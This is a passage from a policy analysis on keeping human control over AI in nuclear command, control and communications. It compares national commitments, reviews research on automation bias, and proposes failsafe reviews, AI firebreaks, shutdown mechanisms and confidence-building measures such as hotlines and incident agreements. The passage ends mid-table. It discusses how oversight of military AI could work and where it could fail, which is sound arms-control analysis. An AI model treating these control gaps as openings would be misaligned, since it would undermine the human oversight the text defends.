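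**China** affirmed with the United States in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a white paper on arms control a year later, it wrote that people must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control. Saalman notes that China had already used the second phrase at the UN in 2021. The phrase may include nuclear weapons, but the Chinese government did not name them, and its definition of human control remains unclear.

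**Russia** wrote in its national report to the 2026 NPT conference that its president makes the decision to use nuclear weapons and that it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", regardless of technological progress. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the report, describes this statement as encouraging and without known precedent from Russia. The phrase "in the field of nuclear weapons" covers much more than a launch decision but specifies no particular action. Russia has resisted more precise commitments elsewhere. In comments to the UN on military AI, it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define them. The commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces has called replacing a person in the decision to use nuclear weapons "currently impractical" because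 the military has not yet fully studied the technology. His objection might no longer apply as the technology improves.

SIPRI found no clear official position from **Israel** or **North Korea**, and the Arms Control Association's later survey lists nothing from either. SIPRI also found no clear position from Russia or India, but both made statements in 2026. Israel would find a promise awkward because it would amount to admitting that it has nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces seems at odds with promising human control, because it provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't specify what people or machines would do.

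### An AI warning on its way to a leader

Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports a 90 per cent chance that missiles are heading for the capital. The report goes straight to the leader, who orders a retaliatory strike although no officer has checked the report against the underlying data.

If a person decided to use nuclear weapons solely because a machine judged that an attack was under way, a promise of human control over "the decision to use" them would not be broken. India's posted statement and the US-Chinese affirmation therefore offer no protection in this case. Section 1638 probably offers none either, since people would still have to act to carry out the president's order. The three-power commitment does apply, because judging whether an attack is under way is critical to informing the decision, and the three governments have promised human control and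 involvement at that stage too.

| Text | What people are to control | Does it cover the unchecked warning? | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-British-French working paper, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes | Political commitment |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The same actions, for starting and ending nuclear use | Yes | Executive policy |
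| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Probably | Executive policy |
| US section 1638, 2024 | Execution of the president's decisions | Probably not | Statute |
| British defence AI strategy, 2022 | Nuclear weapons, under political control | Unclear | Government policy |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "The field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Policy statement |
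| Chinese white paper, 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Unclear, since a warning network may not count as a weapon system | Policy statement |
| Indian statement, 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No | Diplomatic statement |
| Pakistani submission to the UN | Decisions on nuclear use, with "meaningful" control | Unclear, since Pakistan has not defined "meaningful" | Diplomatic statement |

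Even the broad wording does not specify how much a person must do. An analyst who checks the warning against a second sensor and an officer who glances at it and forwards it both count as involved. McGuire says that reading the American policy as a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be used throughout the system, including in early warning, with the president alone deciding on nuclear use.

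The word "executing" raises a similar difficulty about what happens after the decision. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* quotes a US general who wants AI to find the fastest and most secure route for a message from the national leadership to the forces that would fire. The general argues that a human operator could not tell which routes an enemy had compromised. If choosing the route is critical to executing an order, the United States has promised human control over a task the general thinks humans cannot do. Officials could reply that routing is a technical matter, and that people would still issue the order and act on it.

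The former officials in the ChinaTalk interview insist on a human decision for the first nuclear use but are less firm about later decisions. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, imagines a president approving a strike option once and autonomous weapons then attacking their assigned targets without further approval. The United States has no such weapons in its nuclear forces now. McGuire thinks that once a nuclear war had begun, AI might make many decisions, possibly including some on further nuclear use. His view is hard to reconcile with the posture review's promise, which applied "in all cases" and covered ending nuclear use as well as starting it.

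The work of informing a decision can also begin long before a crisis. US Strategic Command and other military commands nominate and vet nuclear targets, and the defence secretary approves the resulting plans. If software proposed some of those targets, it would influence the options the president has in a crisis. SIPRI found that governments had not yet fully specified which actions they regard as critical.

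### Legal force and the risk of reversal

None of these texts is a treaty, and only section 1638 is law. The governments could abandon or reword the others without notifying anyone.

Section 1638, which became law in December 2024, is harder to undo because a president cannot repeal it. Congress would have to pass another law in public. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US legislation, prints the section's policy statement as a note to Title 10, the part of the US Code on the armed forces. However, the section includes no penalty or reporting duty, and the words "should not compromise" leave the executive branch to judge its own conduct. The passage in favor of AI in warning networks is only a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion.

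A stricter bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require human oversight of all processes that inform or execute a nuclear launch. This requirement is close to the three-power commitment but would have legal force. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a US foreign policy group, recommends such legislation to prepare for deeper talks with China.

US executive policy can change more easily. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no formal posture review and thought the declaratory policy of President Trump's first term "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*. That policy dates from 2018, four years before the United States promised to keep a human in the loop. The acting US representative to the Conference on Disarmament repeated the promise in October 2025 and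 stood by the three-power commitment, according to *Nuclear command and control* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and the administration reaffirmed the promise in May 2026, after Colby's remarks. In August the Arms Control Association (2026) reported that the Pentagon was planning to revise its guidance on using nuclear weapons. The law requires a report on new guidance before it takes effect, but that requirement would not obviously apply if an administration only dropped its public promise on human control.

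Russia based its statement partly on its military doctrine and its principles of nuclear deterrence, which the government last revised in November 2024. China changed its wording from "the decision to use nuclear weapons" to "relevant weapons systems" in about a year, and outsiders cannot tell whether its policy changed or its officials returned to a familiar phrase.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm human control and put it into practice. The resolution quotes both the US-Chinese wording and the broader commitment, which it attributes to France and Britain alone. It goes further than either by calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems as a whole, but it does not bind states. The United States had already called efforts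 to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) to the Assembly's disarmament committee. As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice or enforce it.

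## Is a promise of human control enough?

The main objection to relying on promises of human control is that a leader can keep the formal authority to use nuclear weapons while machines shape what the leader sees, which options are available and how long there is to choose. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led an early Pentagon AI programme, welcomes the promises but argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that they draw attention away from a harder problem, that AI throughout the armed forces may give leaders false confidence in their information. NTI (2025), a US non-profit that works on nuclear security, reports a similar concern among its science advisers, who feared that a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient". The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

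Leaders have always depended on others to tell them what is happening in a crisis, and Shanahan accepts that some effects of AI may differ little from those of earlier technology. However, software lacks the standing of a human adviser, whom a leader can ask to explain a judgement and can hold responsible for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, adds that Congress often confirms or promotes the officials who advise a US president.

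### From sensor to leader

Suppose a satellite detects a burst of heat near a rival's missile base during a crisis. Software first screens the signal to determine whether to alert an officer. If it classifies the heat as a forest fire, nobody may check the signal again, while everyone who handles a report of a launch starts from the software's label.

A second program then combines the signal with radar tracks and other intelligence. US forces already use rule-based AI to merge early-warning data from several command centres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Merging saves time but can hide disagreement. If one sensor shows a launch and another shows nothing, the officer might see only a single score of 70 per cent.

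A display could describe the same image in different words and colours. The Federation of American Scientists contrasts a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that reads "missile launch preparation detected".

Software could also help choose which strike plans reach the leader. The Arms Control Association warns that algorithm-generated menus may leave out more creative solutions. If a menu lists three strikes but not waiting or calling the rival, the leader can still do either, but has to think of it unprompted.

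Some workshop participants feared that quick analysis would encourage quick decisions. In some crises, people already have too little time to question a machine's assessment. After the fighting of May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to SIPRI.

AI may also have influenced the leader before the alarm. A week earlier, an analyst might have used a language model to summarise intelligence on the rival's intentions, and the summary might have passed through several reports without any mention of the model. Shanahan wants US security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI (software that produces text or images) has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

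### Do people defer to machines?

How much a promise of human control matters depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this tendency on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

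People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice an estimated 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But their measure includes sensible changes after correct advice, so it reflects how much people relied on AI, not how often AI misled them.

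A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), comes closer to measuring error. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. These rates include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the team estimated the rates at about 8 and 18 per cent, using a statistical model.

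Kahn and colleagues also looked for algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. They found it in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the public's. But judging by the totals, these figures appear to include rounds in which a participant had agreed with the AI from the start and had nothing to change, so they are a poor measure of distrust.

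A study of Israeli military personnel offers better evidence of aversion to AI advice. According to its summary, quoted in the Schneier on Security blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 personnel in two experiments. Participants were strongly averse to the system's advice, especially when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's reasoning reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

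More senior officers also seem to trust AI selectively. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions and found that their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight features. The survey recorded opinions about hypothetical systems, which may not predict how an officer would respond to a real alarm.

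### Would trained nuclear crews behave differently?

None of these experiments tested nuclear crews or heads of state. Crews train for years, work in teams and follow procedures that require confirmation, which should make them harder to mislead than a student at a screen. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute predicted in a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists workshop that people would be unlikely to oppose an AI system that reported a nuclear launch. The results from West Point and Israel give some reason to doubt such a general prediction.

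Other differences suggest the opposite. Participants in the aircraft test could look at the picture again, whereas an officer in a bunker may see only the machine's conclusion. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy, so crews may doubt a proven system less readily than Stanislav Petrov doubted a new one in 1983. The test also could not measure what happens when a system misses a threat and the operator, hearing no alarm, does nothing.

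Procedures may matter more than psychology. If standing orders require a crew to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a disciplined crew will obey even if its members are sceptical. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a separate danger, created by senior commanders.

Too little trust in a machine can be just as harmful. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected this and shot the airliner down. In a nuclear crisis, the equivalent would be an officer ignoring software that had correctly identified an attack warning as false.

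### What would count as control?

Diplomats have gone further in defining human control for conventional autonomous weapons than for nuclear command. SIPRI cites a 2024 UN report on the autonomous weapons talks that lists what an operator should be able to do: exercise judgement, restrict the system's tasks and targets, limit where and for how long it operates, change its mission, and switch it off. The operator also needs enough information about the system and the situation.

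Much of this could apply to a nuclear warning. An officer or leader would need to know that AI had produced the assessment, have other evidence to compare it with, be shown waiting as an option, have time to think, and be able to stop whatever the warning had set in motion. A leader with one screen and 45 seconds would still make the decision in person, but without most of these conditions in place.

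Governments disagree about such criteria even for conventional weapons. Russia and the United States object to the usual terms, and Britain thinks the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. SIPRI therefore recommends separate talks on nuclear systems, focused on particular functions. Jon Wolfsthal, director of global risk at the Federation of American Scientists, has found that arguments become more constructive once people discuss specific uses. He would start with the uses that almost everyone considers too dangerous.

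### Measures that could back up the promise

A state can adopt most of the practical measures alone, but a rival would see little of what it had done.

| Measure | Can a state act alone? | Could a rival see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sources of warning | Yes, if it can afford them | Partly: satellites and large radars are visible, but their software is not |
| Limits on AI in particular functions | Yes | No, apart from a public announcement |
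| Testing standards | Yes | It could read published standards, but not check the results |
| Training | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Failsafe review | Yes | It could learn that a review had taken place, but probably not the findings |
| Automated firebreaks | Yes, in its own systems | No |
| End to launch on warning | Yes | Not from a declaration; partly if the state removed warheads from missiles |

The measures can therefore prevent a state's own mistakes but do little to reassure a rival. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that states would imagine their adversaries had connected early warning directly to automatic launch. Some governments may even want rivals to doubt that humans are in control. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have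 less control over them.

**Independent warning.** Even a small overlap in errors can remove most of the benefit of a second warning system. Suppose each of two systems raises a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. If they fail independently, both will do so on the same day only once in 10 billion days. But if shared software means that one in ten of the first system's false alarms also appears on the second, both will raise false alarms once in a million days, 10,000 times as often. A state that buys new sensors and runs all their data through one AI model may therefore gain much less than it expects. Keeping one source free of machine learning, or at least showing officers each sensor's result separately, would preserve more of the benefit.

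**Testing.** In February 2025, participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging proposals to add AI to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the federation's summary of a second meeting a year later, reports that participants still saw significant room for policy to reduce the risks. SIPRI suggests borrowing from the European Union's AI Act, which places heavier duties on providers of riskier systems. A defence ministry could likewise demand more evidence for software that interprets an attack than for software that schedules repairs.

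Now is a good time to set such standards, because requirements are easier to write into new systems than to impose on finished ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* estimates that the United States will spend at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years on modernising its nuclear forces, and much of the present command network is too old to run AI. Tests will still leave large gaps, because there have been few nuclear crises to provide data. Shanahan considers exercises and war games essential but says that no simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis.

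The West Point results are encouraging, although Kahn and colleagues cannot prove that training caused them. The cadets volunteered for the study, knew more about AI than the public sample and did better in the practice rounds, and the team tested them three years after the public. Given the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found, a short introductory course might also do harm by giving people confidence without much understanding. Crews probably need repeated practice with systems that are sometimes wrong, under realistic pressure. They also need to keep practising without AI, since the Federation of American Scientists warns that their own skills may otherwise decline.

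### Limits that keep the useful applications

Some uses of AI could make nuclear forces safer, and a broad ban would give up those gains. Software can predict when a component will fail, help guard warheads and verify that a message comes from a legitimate sender. Shanahan expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design and weapon safety, with minimal risk in many cases. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop were least worried about uses with clear measures of success, plenty of real data and time for a person to check the output. They worried most about planning, targeting and decision support, where reliable data are scarce and a mistake could be catastrophic.

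One weakness of the ranking is that it places rule-based AI for early warning among the lower-stakes uses, even though a false alarm there can reach a leader within minutes. The danger depends on what the output triggers as well as on the type of software.

The four main participants in this debate want different kinds of limits on AI in nuclear forces, but none proposes removing it altogether. The Federation of American Scientists would bar AI from launch authority and other sensitive components, and would compare every proposed use with non-AI alternatives. SIPRI doubts that states would accept blanket bans and favours standards backed by law or regulation, along with an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons. Shanahan would prohibit a use if a thorough study showed that its combined effects were too dangerous. The Arms Control Association puts more weight on a formal, ideally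 binding commitment by the major nuclear-armed states.

Limiting particular functions requires an inventory of what is already in use, and sources disagree about whether NC3 already includes AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop had heard in February 2025 that AI was already part of US early warning and signal processing. The disagreement may partly reflect different definitions, since the workshop's definition of AI included older, rule-based programs. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission. That mission extends beyond NC3, so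 the remark does not establish whether NC3 itself uses AI.

An inventory would be a large task. The US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) network contains more than 200 programmes, and the Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems. Many conventional sensors and intelligence networks also feed into it. A limit that covered only formal NC3 systems would miss, for example, a week-old intelligence summary written by a language model.

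### Failsafe reviews and firebreaks

A failsafe review examines nuclear weapons and their command systems for anything that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States conducted one in 2022, and SIPRI recommends that future reviews cover the failure of AI models and threats to information security. Shanahan proposes broader, repeated studies of AI in nuclear command and in the conventional systems around it, with help from technology companies and from "red teams" that play the adversary. Such a review could follow a simulated warning up to the president and record each point where software selected, merged or reworded the information. It would have little effect if the government were free to ignore the findings.

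The Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. It does not specify a design. One version might prevent an AI system from raising the alert level of nuclear forces or sending drones towards a rival's missile base until a named officer approves. Another might be a shutdown mechanism like the one SIPRI describes, which is modelled on a promise technology companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

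Nuclear command systems must always carry out an authorised order and never an unauthorised one. A firebreak that makes unauthorised action less likely could also block a valid order, and an enemy who learned how to trigger it could use it to disarm the state. Military commanders will therefore probably accept firebreaks more readily around conventional drones and planning software than around launch orders. Firebreaks may also be difficult to build for AI agents, which act on their own initiative. Shanahan expects that enforcing prohibitions on such agents will be much harder than directing them towards a task.

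### More time to decide

Supporters of AI in NC3 often argue that it would give leaders more time, but the Federation of American Scientists points out that changes in doctrine might achieve the same result at lower risk. The most obvious change would be to end launch on warning. A leader who planned to wait until an attack had been confirmed on the ground would gain more time than faster software could provide, and would learn that an alarm was false when no missiles landed.

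The Arms Control Association urges states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, but SIPRI concludes that states with such postures appear to be holding to them more firmly. The United States keeps the option of firing its land-based missiles before incoming warheads explode. A retired Chinese missile officer, Yang Chengjun, has said that China can retaliate before an enemy's weapons land. India stores some missiles in sealed canisters that allow it to attach the warheads in advance, which some analysts see as a step toward prompt retaliation.

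One military reason for their reluctance is that missiles in fixed silos may not survive an attack. Waiting to launch is easier for a state that also has submarines, such as the United States, than for one with a small and vulnerable force. A declaration would also be easy to reverse, and a rival could not confirm it. Removing warheads from missiles would be more convincing, but putting them back during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack.

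SIPRI sees a possible opening in the shared danger of launching on warnings that depend on AI. A state could start with a narrower rule that it will never launch before impact based only on an AI-generated warning. This would leave its missiles on alert and require its military planners to give up relatively little, but rivals would have only its word that it followed the rule.

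## Which confidence-building measures suit military AI?

Testing and training at home do little to reassure rivals, so states also need confidence-building measures (CBMs). The CBMs that best suit military AI cover conduct the other side can observe, since nobody can tell from outside what a drone's software will do. Most adapt measures states have already tried, often during the Cold War.

| Measure | Main precedent | What became of the precedent | Version for military AI |
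|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line | US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Leaders used it in several crises | A channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Rules for encounters | US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Collisions became fewer and milder | An agreement on incidents with autonomous craft |
| Notice of launches and exercises | US-Soviet agreement, 1988; Russian-Chinese agreement, 2009 | Both became routine | Notice of exercises and tests with autonomous craft |
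| Shared warning data | US-Russian centre, agreed in 2000 | It never opened | Comparing alarms, including those that AI produces |
| Exchanges on doctrine, testing and safety | Scientific cooperation, such as the US-Soviet space mission of 1975 | It built contacts but limited no weapons | Talks on human control and testing methods |
| Markings and closed areas | Ships' lights; "special caution areas" in a US-Soviet agreement of 1989 | Lights are universal; the areas have little public record | Signals for uncrewed craft; zones they must avoid |

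### Who has proposed what

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, made an early case for using CBMs to manage the risks of military AI. In the same year Boulanin and colleagues drew up SIPRI's list for nuclear-armed states. It asks governments to be more open at three levels:

- On AI in general, a government would publish its national strategy and its guidance on testing and cybersecurity.
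- On military AI, it would publish what its forces will and will not do with the technology, describe its research projects and name an office that foreign officials can contact.
- On AI in nuclear forces, it would explain how AI fits into its modernisation plans and how people keep control of early warning. It would guarantee that no launch decision is fully automated. It would also tell others about harmless activities that might look threatening, such as exercises, tests and surveys of the seabed.

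The contact office would help because several ministries usually share responsibility for military AI, and foreign officials can struggle to find the right person. SIPRI's team also proposed expert talks, contacts between armed forces and joint research on testing. The team favoured no-first-use pledges by all nuclear-armed states, but some participants in its workshops, notably Russians and Americans, did not.

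More recent proposals deal more with what happens when something goes wrong. In 2025 SIPRI suggested hotlines for AI-related operations, particularly between India and Pakistan, and rules of conduct for AI-enabled forces. It also suggested national declarations on AI in nuclear forces, which the UN Security Council could reinforce with its own declaration. *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), a commentary from the European Leadership Network, a London-based security think tank, proposes starting with three voluntary steps: exchanges on principles for human control, notice of exercises involving autonomous systems, and special procedures for communicating about AI incidents.

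UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has been more tentative. UNIDIR (2023) left open which forum should develop CBMs for AI, who should take part and whether the measures need verification. In the institute's follow-up study, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas (2024) listed possible measures for states to discuss. She found growing support for such CBMs but no advanced multilateral talks on their content. Governments also disagree about how CBMs should relate to binding rules. In talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan argued that CBMs complement binding rules but cannot replace them. Britain argued that states would need CBMs even if they agreed on a treaty, because a treaty could not serve the same purpose.

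### Crisis lines

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when official messages took hours to arrive. It carried written messages, which gave both sides an exact text and time to translate it. Puscas notes that the hotline combined a telegraph cable with a radio circuit, and that leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

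On 8 June 1967 Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the aircraft were only going to investigate. An AI incident would require a similar quick explanation of something that the other side can see and might misread. But a hotline can also carry threats. On 10 June Premier Alexei Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not halt its advance.

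In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow. Staff at these centres exchange routine notifications in fixed formats, day and night. This keeps the staff in practice and the equipment in working order, and leaves the leaders' hotline free for emergencies. A 2013 US-Russian agreement created a link for cyber incidents, which SIPRI cites as a model for AI.

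A duty officer could use an AI channel to send a standard form listing the system's identity, its position, whether it was armed and what its owner was doing to stop it. The European Leadership Network wants states to test their hotlines regularly and to include AI incidents and cyber disruption in the procedures. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the channel as a confidence-building measure because it restrains neither side's AI and has no verification.

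The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, many of which have no bilateral hotline. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has proposed CATALINK, a single crisis network that all nine could join. Leaders would send short messages from simple devices over several kinds of link, so that the network could keep working if ordinary communications failed. Governments could inspect the open design for backdoors. CATALINK would solve a technical problem, but each government would still have to be willing to hear from the others.

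### Rules for encounters

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often harassed each other at sea. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required them to keep clear of one another, banned simulated attacks and set out signals for announcing manoeuvres. The two navies also agreed to exchange information on collisions and meet every year to review what had gone wrong. A captain could see whether the other ship was complying, so the agreement needed no inspectors.

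*Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security, credits the agreement with reducing the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions. But Soviet warships still deliberately pushed against American ones in the 1980s, more than a decade after the signing.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in a report for CNAS (2021). It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near another state's forces, and might include notice of deployments in disputed areas, military consultations and a hotline for incidents. The rules would not have to be legally binding. Horowitz and Scharre would prefer rules that each side has its own reasons to obey, just as drivers have their own reasons to keep to the agreed side of the road. One example is a declaration that a craft will fire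 only if someone fires at it first. If every state followed this rule, no autonomous craft would start a fight unless its sensors mistook something else for an attack.

Existing rules cover uncrewed craft poorly. According to Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, the main US-Chinese memorandum on air and sea encounters, signed in 2014, appears to exclude uncrewed warships. Under the memorandum, commanders should not shine lasers at people, but it has no guidance on blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel and flew in front of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, then struck it. Shugart argues that these actions would have violated the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

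The easiest remedy would be for one state to declare that it will apply the current rules to uncrewed craft, whether or not others do. Two states could also amend the rules together or negotiate new ones. SIPRI suggests drawing on the voluntary 2014 Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which China, France, Russia and the United States have joined. It also mentions activities such as a planned Australian, British and American trial of AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines. A rule on such uses of AI would lack the main strength of the 1972 agreement, because a submarine's crew could not tell whether anyone was using AI to track it.

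Few studies have examined incident rules for autonomous craft in detail. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to examine whether an agreement is feasible. After one workshop, a participant said that people had probably spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* has since repeated the proposal for an agreement.

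### Notice of launches and exercises

In May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea. Notices go through the risk reduction centres and give the planned date, launch area and impact area. In October 2009, Russia and China signed an agreement to notify each other of missile and space launches, which they extended for ten years in 2020. This shows that China can accept regular notification, at least with a friendly neighbour.

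Advance notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people monitoring early-warning radars. In January 1995, Norway launched a large scientific rocket after informing Russia, but the message had not reached Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was switched on before the rocket fell harmlessly into the sea. If software now screens the radar data, someone would also have to enter the notice into that software. Officers should treat the notice as only one piece of evidence, since an attacker could send a false one to disguise a real launch.

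States could announce exercises and tests with autonomous military craft in advance, giving the dates, the area, the number of craft and whether they would be armed. An announced group of uncrewed vessels searching for submarines would still worry a rival, but less than one that appeared unexplained during a crisis. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes basing such notices on Europe's existing rules for large exercises. Advance notice cannot cover a malfunction, so states would also need a crisis line.

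### Sharing warning data

In June 2000 presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would sit together and exchange data on missile launches. If one country's system raised an alarm, the officers could compare it with what the other country's satellites and radars had detected. Disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed it, relations between the two governments worsened, and the centre never opened.

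States need an independent check on AI-generated alarms, and another country's data could provide one. But a state planning a surprise attack would also report that it had launched nothing. Shared data would therefore be most convincing about launches by third countries, where neither side had an obvious reason to lie. States could start more modestly by describing old false alarms and how their crews recognised them. Even this would reveal something about their sensors, so it may have to wait until relations improve.

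### Exchanges on doctrine, testing and safety

Governments cannot compare policies on human control if they define the term differently. Puscas points to a 2013 decision on cyber security, in which members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe agreed to share lists of national terms voluntarily and to work towards a common glossary. Nuclear-armed states could do the same for "human control" and "decision support", and then describe which steps in their command systems require a person.

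Talks among academics already take place. They are safe because they don't commit governments to anything, but this also limits what they can achieve. Some participants later take government jobs, which Horowitz and Scharre see as a further benefit. Talks between armed forces can cover in more detail how a particular craft will behave, but they are hardest to arrange when distrust is high.

States could exchange testing standards in the way the United States handles legal reviews of new weapons. It promotes the practice of conducting these reviews without releasing the reviews. Civilian scientists could also work together on AI safety, as American and Soviet scientists did on the Apollo-Soyuz space mission in 1975.

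One drawback of success is that better testing would make a rival's weapons more reliable. Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether that is worse than facing a rival whose systems are prone to accidents. Reliability is fairly clearly preferable in nuclear early warning, since a false alarm in one country could kill millions in another. But many officers would prefer an opponent's targeting software for conventional missiles to fail.

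### Markings and closed areas

Autonomous craft could identify themselves with special paint, lights, flags or a radio signal. The most ambitious version, indicating how much a craft can do without its operators, would probably fail. CNAS lists whether a craft is under remote control among the things outsiders cannot readily verify, and many craft switch between modes. Even trained operators have misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing. A signal meaning only "no crew on board" or "out of control" would be easier to understand, and observers could soon tell from the craft's movements whether it was true.

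States could also keep autonomous craft out of certain places, such as demilitarised zones or busy air routes. SIPRI's 2020 study suggested closing some areas to autonomous surveillance craft or limiting how long they may operate. A 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities is a partial precedent because it let the two sides designate "special caution areas" and restrict what their forces did there. It also covered interference with command networks.

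The most dangerous places are often in disputed waters, where a government may fear that staying away will weaken its claim. Shugart thinks permanent zones are unlikely for this reason and suggests that, during a crisis, either side could announce temporary zones where uncrewed craft would operate unarmed. A zone that protects missile submarines would have to be much larger than the area they use, because a rival could otherwise use its boundary to work out where to look for them.

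### An uncrewed vessel rams a warship

Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, an American uncrewed vessel loses contact with its operators and heads at 30 knots for a Chinese destroyer five nautical miles away. It will arrive in ten minutes. If the operators take two minutes to notice, they have eight left to warn the destroyer. A message sent through Washington and Beijing would almost certainly arrive too late, so the nearest American ship would have to radio the destroyer directly.

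Under international collision rules, a ship that cannot manoeuvre properly already signals this with two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. An uncrewed vessel could display the same signal automatically whenever it lost contact. The American ship could add that the Chinese may sink the vessel and that the United States will not treat this as an attack.

In this example the warning fails, the vessel hits the destroyer and several sailors die. The Chinese captain must decide whether this was the start of a larger attack. Ramming is a plausible tactic, since SIPRI cites reports that China itself is developing underwater craft that could ram targets. The captain also has reason to act fast, because CNAS finds that in missile warfare at sea the side that makes the first effective attack is likely to win. If the two sides began striking each other's radars and command networks,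 they might hit some that also serve nuclear forces.

| When | What the United States would need to say | What China would need to say | Why the other side might believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
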